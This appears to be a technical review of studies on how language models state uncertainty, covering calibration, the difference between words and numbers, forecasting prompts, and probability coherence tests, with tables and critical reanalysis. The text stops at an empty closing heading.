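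They measured how much overconfidence increased as the task got harder. A model whose confidence didn't change with difficulty would score about 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 1.00, GPT-4o 0.60 and the reasoning model o3 0.19. Average ECE was 0.150 for ordinary chat models and 0.037 for reasoning models. However, difficulty is easier to judge in this task than in a physics question, because guessing an age at death to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20.

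### "Out of 100 similar cases"

Forecasts of world events allow a different test, because the forecaster can think about how often similar events have happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had all finished training before the questions were settled.

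The plain prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. The frequency prompt added "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The base-rate prompt asked for the historical frequency of similar events and told the model to adjust it for the specific case. The Bayesian prompt told the model to start with a prior probability and update it after each new piece of information. All four prompts required a percentage as the final answer, so the study tests whether thinking about cases helps, not whether a count is a better response format.

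The table shows changes in the Brier score compared with the plain prompt; negative numbers are improvements. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, while the simpler one treated all forecasts as independent. With 37 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance, so the p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| Prompt | Change, main analysis | Corrected p | Change, simpler analysis | Corrected p |
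|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.014 | 0.13 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian | +0.030 | below 0.001 | +0.025 | 0.04 |

In the main analysis, the paper lists a corrected p-value of 0.774 for both the frequency and base-rate prompts, but it appears to have applied the correction twice. The frequency prompt's test statistic of −2.56 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of 0.01, which becomes 0.13 after one correction. The benefit still isn't statistically significant, but the evidence for it is stronger than the listed p-value implies.

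Schoenegger and colleagues call the effects of prompting negligible. That slightly understates the estimated benefit of the frequency prompt, which was the largest of the 37 prompts, at 0.014 in Brier score. An improvement of that size would be well worth having if it were real, since the models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The second study in the same paper makes that less likely. It used the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A prompt that combined base rates with "out of 100 similar cases" improved the Brier score by only 0.004, less than either had alone. Combining frequencies with step-by-step reasoning improved it by 0.008. Neither improvement was significant. In the first study, asking for several reference classes and weighting them by relevance had also improved the score by only 0.004.

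Some of the frequency prompt's apparent benefit could also have come from lower forecasts overall. Its average forecast was 42.7%, compared with 45.3% for the plain prompt. If 35% of the events happened, for example, lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would by itself improve the Brier score by about 0.005. Lowering forecasts this way would help on any set of questions where most events don't happen, whether or not the model had thought about similar cases.

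In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 78 events from Google's internal prediction market, of which only about a quarter happened. A plain prompt scored 0.122 and a base-rate strategy scored 0.156 (lower is better). They suspected that the plain prompt did well mainly because the model tended to give low probabilities.

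That can't be why the base-rate strategy did worse, though. Pratt and colleagues also gave separate scores for events that happened and events that didn't. With the base-rate strategy, the score for events that didn't happen barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.053, but the score for events that did happen worsened from 0.341 to 0.455. So the strategy made the model worse at recognizing the exceptions, a known danger of relying on base rates. With only about 20 such events, the difference could also be due to chance.

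The harm from the Bayesian prompt is better established, since it was significant in both analyses. The prompt also moved forecasts further from 50%, by 20 points on average compared with 13 for the plain prompt. One plausible reason is that the model counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose an event starts at even odds and three news reports each seem to double the odds. Updating on all three gives 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three repeat one announcement, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names seemed to do worse than his standard prompt, but he had only skimmed the results and advised readers to treat the observation with caution.

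### Natural frequencies in word problems

Medical-test problems supply all the figures, so the model doesn't have to choose a reference class. Early chatbots handled these problems inconsistently. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave several of them a mammography problem whose correct answer was 7.7%. In the original tests, ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 used Bayes's theorem and got it right, while Google's Bard answered 10%. The paper also reports GPT answers of 10%. It describes 10% as the rate of the disease, but that description must contain an error, because a positive result on a useful test should raise the probability above that rate, and 7.7% is below it.

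Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, looked at whether reasoning models use natural frequencies. The problem was a puzzle for schoolchildren. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the book next to the cat. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says that the card isn't next to it. Bayes's theorem gives

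$$P(\text{next to cat} \mid \text{cat denies it}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.18}{0.27} = \frac{2}{3}$$

With natural frequencies, a child can picture 100 hidden cards. Ninety are next to the cat, which falsely denies having 18 of them. Ten are elsewhere, and the cat truthfully denies having 9 of those. Of the 27 denials, 18 are lies, so if the cat denies having a card, the card is probably next to the cat.

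Without hints, the models didn't use natural frequencies to solve the puzzle. Araya then named Gigerenzer's natural-frequency strategy in the prompt, and in later versions told the models to represent the cases as plastic blocks and color them. The models followed these suggestions only some of the time and kept going back to symbolic reasoning with probabilities, a tendency Araya calls a "phobia" of natural frequencies.

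That word is too negative for a harmless habit. The formula and the blocks give the same answer, so a model that can multiply loses nothing by using the formula. The habit matters for Araya's purpose, which was to find explanations that children could learn from. It provides little evidence about whether natural frequencies make models more accurate, because every prompt stated the problem in percentages. The models had to do the multiplication themselves, and avoiding that step is the main advantage of natural frequencies.

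The puzzle is also a poor test of accuracy. The models had to work out from coordinates which book was next to the cat, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in the geometry. The prompt then asked whether book 3 was correct, which it was, so a model could get the right answer by agreeing.

Models may miscount when they are given the raw cases instead of totals. Zaroukian, in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, told GPT-4o mini about 100 coin flips or draws from a bag, 70 with one result and 30 with the other. Some prompts gave the totals and others listed every result. When given the list, the model usually began by summarizing it, often incorrectly. One summary listed 62 black balls and 48 white ones, a total of 110 for 100 draws. Asked to predict the next ten results, the model chose the more common one more than 80% of the time on average, and giving it totals or a list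 made no consistent difference. These were predictions rather than stated probabilities, so they can't be scored for calibration. The miscounts are still a reason to give a model the totals, or have a program count them.

### Odds and "1 in N"

No published experiment appears to have compared odds or "1 in N" with percentages in language models while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The effect of these formats on models is therefore unknown, including for rare events, where the choice of format matters most.

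The nearest thing to a test of odds framing is a prompt in the second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which human superforecasters had written for an earlier forecasting benchmark. The model must rephrase the question as a statement and give odds that it is true, imagining a bet if that helps. It then generates two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each is true, and combines everything into a final answer between 0 and 100. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant effect in the study's main analysis.

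This result can't be attributed to the odds, because any of the prompt's other steps, or the conversion at the end, could have caused it. A 30% chance is odds of 0.43 to 1, and a model that turned 0.43 directly into 43% would overstate the probability. This error always makes the forecast too high, because $p/(1-p)$ is always larger than $p$. The prompt's average forecast was 50%, while the averages for individual models over all prompts were reported as between 41.5% and 44.8%. The higher average is consistent with the conversion error, but also with a tendency to think of related statements that make the event more likely.

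The questions weren't suited to testing odds either. In the first study, which used the same 100 questions, the average forecast was only 12 to 20 percentage points from 50%, depending on the prompt. A scale that can express 1 in 10,000 makes little difference to a forecast of, say, 35%.

The answer format makes a large difference for an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. If a model must answer with a whole percentage, its closest options are 0%, which means the event is impossible, and 1%, which is 100 times too high. Answering 1% adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but it makes the expected log score about ten times worse than the best possible. An insurer who set premiums from that 1% would charge 100 times too much.

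A finer scale might not be enough to correct estimates that are too high. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the models' average confidence was 34.2% when they had to guess an age at death to within a year, although they could answer with any decimal between 0 and 1. The true probability was 9.6%. Switching such a model to "1 in N" might lower its estimates, as it seemed to do in the extinction survey, but they could fall too far. A model that went from 34% to 1 in 1,000 would become less accurate by the log score.

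## Experiments on models: words against numbers

How researchers convert words such as "likely" into probabilities can change whether the same verbal answers from a model look better or worse calibrated than numerical ones.

### Two ways to score a word

A word such as "likely" can be converted to a probability in two ways. Researchers can survey people about what percentage the word means to them and use the average, or they can use how often the model has been right when it said the word. Suppose a model calls 100 answers "likely" and 55 of them are right. If people read "likely" as 70%, the model is overconfident by 15 points under the first method. Under the second, "likely" means 55%, so there is no gap.

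The human table measures how far the model's words would mislead an ordinary reader. The model's own record is what matters to a reader who has tracked its past answers and knows how often the ones it called "likely" were correct.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. One prompt asked for a best guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. Another asked for a guess and an expression from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers converted these expressions to probabilities in two ways. The first used values from a survey of 123 people on social media. The second used each model's own accuracy with each expression, which they calculated on four fifths of the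 questions and tested on the rest.

For Claude 2 on SciQ, whether words or numbers were better calibrated depends on how the words are converted to probabilities. Its numbers had an ECE of 0.204. Its words had an ECE of 0.238 when converted with the human table, which is worse, and 0.049 when converted with the model's own record, which is far better.

That last comparison unfairly favors the words, because using the model's own record is a form of recalibration. Tian and colleagues also recalibrated the numbers with temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities to the same power, chosen to fit past answers, and then rescales them. This cut the ECE of Claude 2's numbers to 0.054 and removed almost all of the words' advantage.

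The same thing happens across all five models and three question sets. These are averages of the 15 published ECEs:

| Treatment | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (words scored by the human table) | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Each word scored by the model's own record | not applicable | 0.07 |

Fitting to past answers made much more difference than the choice between words and numbers. The numbers' lead after temperature scaling comes entirely from TruthfulQA, as both formats average 0.07 on the other two question sets. The words' lead in the bottom row is partly due to a more flexible correction, which adjusts each expression separately, whereas temperature scaling has only one setting.

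### What the 2023 results showed

Tian and colleagues concluded that models could express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. This surprised them, because language models had long had trouble with numbers. Their results are stronger evidence that numbers work as well as words than that numbers work better. Without any correction, words had the lower ECE in eight of the 15 comparisons. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still one of the cleanest comparisons, because the models never gave a number and a word together.

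Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and the same study tested whether this also improves models' calibration. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, lowered ECE for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, it raised ECE for Claude 1 and GPT-4, lowered it for two others and left one unchanged.

Asking for four guesses seems to have helped mainly by lowering confidence. On TruthfulQA, where every model was very overconfident with one guess, ECE fell but all five models became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The measure of separation, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept, also falls when accuracy does, so some of the decline may come from worse guesses.

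### Eighty models and a judge

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached a conclusion more favorable to words. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. In one prompt, they asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording if the model was unsure. They then deleted the number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain the rest of the response sounded. For models that provided token probabilities, they also calculated a confidence from those.

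On average, words scored best on both ECE and AUROC, roughly 10% better than the second-best method, but results differed greatly between weak and strong models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, numbers | ECE, words | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
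| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Mistral 7B got a quarter of the questions right, yet its AUROC for words was higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. Llama 4 Maverick tended to give these responses low confidence scores, and many of them were wrong. The high AUROC therefore comes partly from spotting botched responses, which depends little on hedges, and probably doesn't mean that Mistral 7B knew its own limits better. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC for words fell from 0.763 for the smallest model to 0.705 for the 32-billion-parameter one, while the AUROC for numbers rose from 0.526 to 0.689.

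The scoring model may also have been able to answer some of the questions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Catarina Belém and colleagues that models give the same expression a higher probability when it is attached to a statement they treat as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people. Llama 4 Maverick, the scoring model, answered 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and it was given each response's explanation as well as its hedges. It could therefore have scored "probably" lower when the answer was wrong, which would make the words look more informative than they were. Tao and colleagues checked how it scored 13 hedging expressions, and it ranked them sensibly. But the check couldn't detect this problem, because it used statements that nobody could verify, such as whether somebody's boss owns a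 blue car.

These differences explain most of the disagreement with Tian and colleagues. The 2023 models picked one expression from a list, and a fixed table turned it into a number. In the 80-model study, another model scored a whole paragraph, and its average included many models too weak to follow the format. For the stronger models in the table, words and numbers are about equally good, as they were in 2023. The 80-model study also dropped 17% of responses on average because the software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. Weak models lost more responses, which could affect the comparison between models.

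Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that models' confidence was better calibrated when stated in words than in numbers. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then words, then numbers. When they retested some of the models without answer options, words did better than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.490 and 0.537 respectively.

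They scored words using a table of human interpretations, but gave each expression a spread of probabilities instead of a single value. Seven to ten native speakers marked the range they thought each expression covered, and the researchers fitted a curve to the ranges. This method captures how vague a word is, but also penalizes the vagueness. Suppose people are evenly split between reading a word as 60% and as 80%, and the model is right 70% of the time when it uses it. The average reading is exactly right, but half the weight goes into a bin that is 10 points too low and half into one that is 10 points too high, so ECE is 0.10. Words still beat numbers despite this penalty. This fits the 80-model results, where words had their largest lead among weak models, since all the models here were small or medium-sized.

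A human table also takes work to make. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, a 2025 paper, provides a dataset of hedges with human ratings and a small program that converts new hedges to numbers. Terranova and colleagues built a similar program for their seven languages, and its numbers differed from the average human reading by 7.5 points on average. An error of that size could easily determine the result of a close comparison between words and numbers.

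### What models take words to mean

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability words mean, without measuring the models' accuracy. For each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", they asked each model ten times for the probability, from 0 to 100, that an event described that way would happen. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

The models' average readings ranked the expressions in the same order as people's did, and the two almost exactly matched on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. Readings of this word also varied the most from model to model, as they do from person to person.

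The models gave the other expressions slightly higher probabilities than people did. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' averages are about 5 points higher per word. The same calculation gives about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The shift looked slightly larger for negative words, but the evidence was weak.

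A 5-point shift is small compared with how much people disagree. If a model uses "unlikely" for 25% and a reader takes it as 20%, the misreading adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast. The gap for "possible" would add about 0.02, which is a good reason for a model to avoid the word.

Asking for an explanation too usually made answers more consistent, but sometimes it made them worse. In one case, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

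### From a number to a word and back

A model may read words much as people do but choose them differently when it writes. Petridis and colleagues therefore gave each model a number and asked for a matching word or phrase. In a separate request, they asked the same model what number that expression meant. If 85 becomes "very likely" and "very likely" becomes 90, the round-trip error is 5 points. Each model made 150 round trips.

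| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

A model that always answered 50, whatever the word, would have an average error of about 25 points. The two worst models had larger errors. Mistral's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

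Some error is unavoidable, because a model with few expressions has to use each for a range of numbers. If a model's final answers take only $k$ values, spaced evenly, each value has to cover $100/k$ points. The average distance from a random number to the nearest value is then a quarter of that:

$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 gave 15 different final values, so its smallest possible error was 1.7 points. Petridis and colleagues attribute the other 2.8 points to inconsistency, but some of that could come from uneven spacing. A model with many expressions for near-certainty and few for the middle of the scale would have a larger error even if it used each expression consistently.

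The best models lose very little accuracy when they put a probability into words. If GPT-5.5 turned a well-calibrated probability into a word and a reader interpreted the word exactly as GPT-5.5 does, the average error of 4.5 percentage points would add at least 0.002 to the expected Brier score. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the minimum is about 0.02. But the model in this test starts with a number that the researchers know, and a model that hedges its answer to a real question may not have a number to translate.

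### Learning what a word is worth

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 expressions. They then developed VOCAL, a method that learns a value for each expression from whether the model's answers were right, without using those ratings. An answer's confidence is the average value of the expressions it contains. VOCAL chooses the values that give the best log score, so an expression gets a high value if the model tends to be right when it uses it.

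Unlike temperature scaling, learning the values can change the ranking of the words, and therefore AUROC. On the GSM8K math problems, converting GPT-4o's words to numbers with the human table gave an AUROC of 0.41, so answers that sounded more confident were more often wrong. Learned values raised it to about 0.6. On SciQ, values learned from one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72.

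For GPT-4o on SciQ, the learned value for "very likely" is 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the value for "likely" is 0.000, compared with 0.655. Taken literally, the 0.000 would mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely".

The explanation is probably just that the learned values were rescaled. All the values in the list, including 0.355, 0.645, 0.677, 0.710 and 0.839, are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. This would happen if the original values covered a range of only 0.31, in steps of 0.01, and were then stretched to fill the whole scale. If the originals ran from 0.50 to 0.81, for example, "very likely" would have been 0.61. The rescaled values would show the order of the expressions but not how often GPT-4o was right when it used them.

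Even the order is doubtful for rare expressions. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" have exactly the same value, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't use them often enough for separate values to be estimated. To help with rare expressions, the method pulls the values of similar expressions closer together, but it measures similarity by shared three-part sequences. If the parts are letters, "likely" counts as more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely".

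Duan and colleagues compared their method with token probabilities and with agreement among repeated answers, but not with stated numbers. The results therefore show that a model's words become more useful when someone learns what probability each one corresponds to, but not that words are better than numbers. A fair test would require learning a probability for each stated number in the same way, so that "95" could turn out to correspond to 80%.

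### Does a word keep its value?

A learned table is useful only if "probably" means the same thing on the next set of questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They used the model's internal confidence as the standard, rather than its accuracy. To measure internal confidence in each sentence of an answer, they asked the model the same question several more times and counted the new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. If eight of ten don't contradict it, the model's internal confidence in the sentence is 80%. A word's value on a dataset is the average internal confidence in the sentences that contain it.

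They then used those values to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. The average error was between 8 and 16 points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and between 12 and 29 points on other datasets.

| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points |
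| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points |

A model can have a small error without using its words well. The words' values were also close together, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose values on a typical dataset had a standard deviation of only 8% of their average. If every word goes with about 90% confidence, predicting 90% each time will work well on any similar dataset, but readers learn almost nothing from the choice of word.

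The order of the words seemed more stable across datasets than their values, largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging, which Liu and Cohan included by counting "no hedge" as an expression. With "no hedge" included, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39, though for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation was still 0.78. Terranova and colleagues cite *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) for the conclusion that such expressions don't reliably reflect a model's uncertainty.

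For most models, a word's value also rose on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" corresponded to higher confidence on easy datasets than on hard ones. People may do something similar when they call an answer "probably right" by the standards of a particular quiz. This variation is a problem for a fixed table, which gives each word a single value. Suppose answers marked "probably" are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, with equally many of each. The best single value is 75%, which looks perfectly calibrated over the whole set but is 15 points off on each half.

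### Lost or shifted?

Using words instead of numbers both loses information and shifts the stated probabilities, but the shift is the larger problem. If words lost much information, they should be clearly worse than numbers even after a good correction. After fitting both formats to past answers, Tian and colleagues found that words had the lower (better) Brier score in seven comparisons and numbers in seven, with one tie. With words converted to probabilities using a table of human interpretations, numbers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

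Using words instead of numbers probably loses little information, because models don't use most of the detail a numerical scale allows. Dai and Wang found that three values covered at least 78% of each model's answers on the 0–100 scale. A list of ten well-separated expressions could carry as much information. Letting a model hedge in its own words is worse, since it can leave the hedge out or use several expressions for about the same level of confidence.

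The right correction for a model changes with the questions, for numbers as well as words, so a single table for each model isn't enough, as it would be if the shift were steady. Without correction, GPT-4's numbers had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, while its words had 0.051 and 0.241. A correction learned on TriviaQA would have left both formats badly overconfident on TruthfulQA. None of these studies learned values for words and numbers on one set of questions and compared how well they worked on another, so it isn't known which format keeps its meaning better from one set to another.

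## Coherence tests: do equivalent questions get matching probabilities?

Researchers need to know which answers were right to measure calibration, but not to test coherence. A coherence test therefore works as well for an election in 2028 as for a quiz with an answer key.

### Five questions about the weather

Suppose a model answers five questions about a randomly chosen day in England, each in a separate conversation. It gives 40% for rain, 65% for no rain, 50% for cold, 35% for "rain and cold" and 45% for "rain or cold".

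| Rule | The model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain) + P(no rain) = 100% | 40% + 65% = 105% | 5 points too high |
| P(rain and cold) is at most P(rain) and at most P(cold) | 35%, against 40% and 50% | passes |
| P(rain or cold) is at least P(rain) and at least P(cold) | 45%, against 40% and 50% | 5 points too low |
| P(rain) + P(cold) = P(rain and cold) + P(rain or cold) | 90%, against 80% | 10 points apart |

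The two sums in the last rule must be equal because a cold, rainy day counts twice in each, and a day that is only cold or only rainy counts once in each.

The failures don't show which answers are wrong, but they do show that the model could have done better whatever the weather. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of rain and no rain, and let $d = p + q - 1$ be the mismatch. Subtracting $d/2$ from each makes them add up to 1. Whether or not it rains, this lowers their average squared error by exactly

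$$\frac{d^2}{4}$$

For example, if a model gives 60% to both, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. Giving 50% to both would have averaged 0.25. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative closer to the truth. But the guaranteed improvement is small for small mismatches, since a 10-point mismatch raises the Brier score by only 0.0025.

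Passing the tests proves much less than failing them, because a model that answers 50% to every question satisfies all four rules in the table. Detecting such a model requires another rule, such as P(rain) + P(cold but no rain) = P(rain or cold). The model breaks this rule because its answers add up to 100% on the left side but give 50% on the right.

### Support theory

People break these rules in a regular way, and support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description makes an event seem more probable because it brings more evidence to mind. If $s(A)$ is the support that a person finds for the description $A$, the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

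$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and each has a support of 1 when someone considers it by name. "One of the other two" should then have a support of 2, but a person who doesn't think through both might give it only 1.5. Each disease then gets a probability of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, so the three add up to 120%. Each disease and its complement still add up to 100%, because the complement gets 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Naming the other two diseases can raise their joint support to 2 and their probability to 67%.

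In this example, the person answers in percentages throughout and only the description changes. To show an effect of response format, an experiment has to keep the description the same and change the form of the answer. Most coherence tests on models use a single format, so any mismatch they find comes from how the question describes the event or from chance.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. Half were about English weather in 2025, and half about political or social events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. Each model had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. It gave separate probabilities for single events and for combinations of them, and the researchers put these into equations that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent.

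The models' probabilities violated the equations in a pattern also seen in people. When an equation had as many plus terms as minus terms, as in P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, the left side averaged close to zero. It averaged above zero when there was one extra plus term, and higher still when there were two. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases and then shift the result towards 50%. If $\theta$ is the underlying probability, $N$ the number of imagined cases and $\beta$ the strength of the shift, the average answer is

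$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\theta + 0.1$. The 0.1s cancel when an equation has as many plus terms as minus terms, but each additional plus term adds 0.1. A rival theory, in which random noise distorts coherent probabilities, predicts the same pattern, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

The formula also shows why complements are an easy test to pass. The probabilities of two complementary answers add up to $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, so a model can pass on average even if all its probabilities are too close to 50%.

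Imannezhad (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 553 Americans from an earlier study. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the participants had judged the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states or combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time playing a person of the same age, sex, education and home state as one participant. Imannezhad instructed it to give first impressions and to answer as if it didn't know the result.

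| Test | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mismatch between the two candidates' chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average mismatch when four exclusive combinations should total 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| "And" judgments above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgments below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |

A total can fall at most 100 points short of 100%, so an average mismatch of 125 points means that many people's totals were above 200%. GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events added up to almost exactly 100%, but in nearly a fifth of its "and" judgments it made a conjunction error, rating a combination as more likely than at least one of its parts, as people do in the Linda problem. Only 0.5% of these errors put the combination above both of its parts, compared with 37% of people's.

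Many of GPT-5's errors were probably tiny. On average, it gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. Trump was so much stronger in Missouri that winning Ohio would almost guarantee winning both, so a sensible estimate of his chance of winning both is just below 68%. An answer of 69% counts as a conjunction error, but a minor one. The average size of the errors was close to zero.

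Across the 553 runs, the rates of "and" and "or" errors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad relates this to quantum models of judgment, in which thinking about one event changes the judgment of the next. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5's probabilities for opposite events add up to 100%. For example, "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the opposite of "Biden wins both". If GPT-5 gives Biden a 9% chance of winning Missouri but an 11% chance of winning both states, it makes an "and" error of 2 points. It would then give Trump a 91% chance of winning Missouri but an 89% chance of winning at least one of the two states, which is an "or" error of the same size.

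GPT-5's training data could also have included the 2020 election results, so Imannezhad ran 100 more sessions about a 2028 election with unnamed candidates. Error rates fell to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", so exposure to the 2020 results doesn't explain the low error rates.

### Asked together or apart

GPT-5 could always see its last seven answers as it worked through the 78 questions, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave the second of its two probabilities for Ohio, one for Biden and one for Trump, it could see the first and only had to subtract it from 100. The near-perfect complements therefore show that GPT-5 keeps its answers consistent when it can see them, but not that it would give matching answers to two users who each asked one of the questions.

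The next 72 questions were each about two states. After the first seven, none of the single-state answers remained in view, so most of the "and" and "or" judgments were harder to keep consistent with them, which may be why errors remained there. Imannezhad argues that coherence depends on how a model generates probabilities and that memory should matter little, but didn't test other memory lengths. Being able to see earlier answers can't explain why GPT-5 did better than people, who had judged both candidates in the same block of questions and were still 25 points off.

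A study of dice gives some evidence that asking related questions together matters, at least for a small model. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma 2 9B for intuitive probabilities of 480 dice events, such as the sum of several rolls exceeding a given number, and asked about each event's complement in a separate request. Because the true probabilities are known, the researchers could measure accuracy as well as coherence.

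| Method | Average mismatch | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Asked separately | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Asked separately, each answer divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Asked together, with reasoning allowed | about 0 | 0.07 |

Asking for both estimates together removed the mismatch and made them significantly more accurate. But in the joint request the model could also reason before answering, which it hadn't done in the separate requests, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning or the pairing helped.

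Much of the improvement in accuracy could also have come from making the two answers match. Subtracting half the mismatch from each answer is guaranteed to lower the error by $d^2/4$. Dividing by the total, which didn't help, has no such guarantee. The published average and confidence interval for the mismatch imply that $d^2/4$ averages about 0.014 here, so subtracting half the mismatch would have lowered the error from 0.093 to about 0.08 without any new judgments. Asking the two questions together lowered it to 0.07.

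### Forecasts that contradict each other

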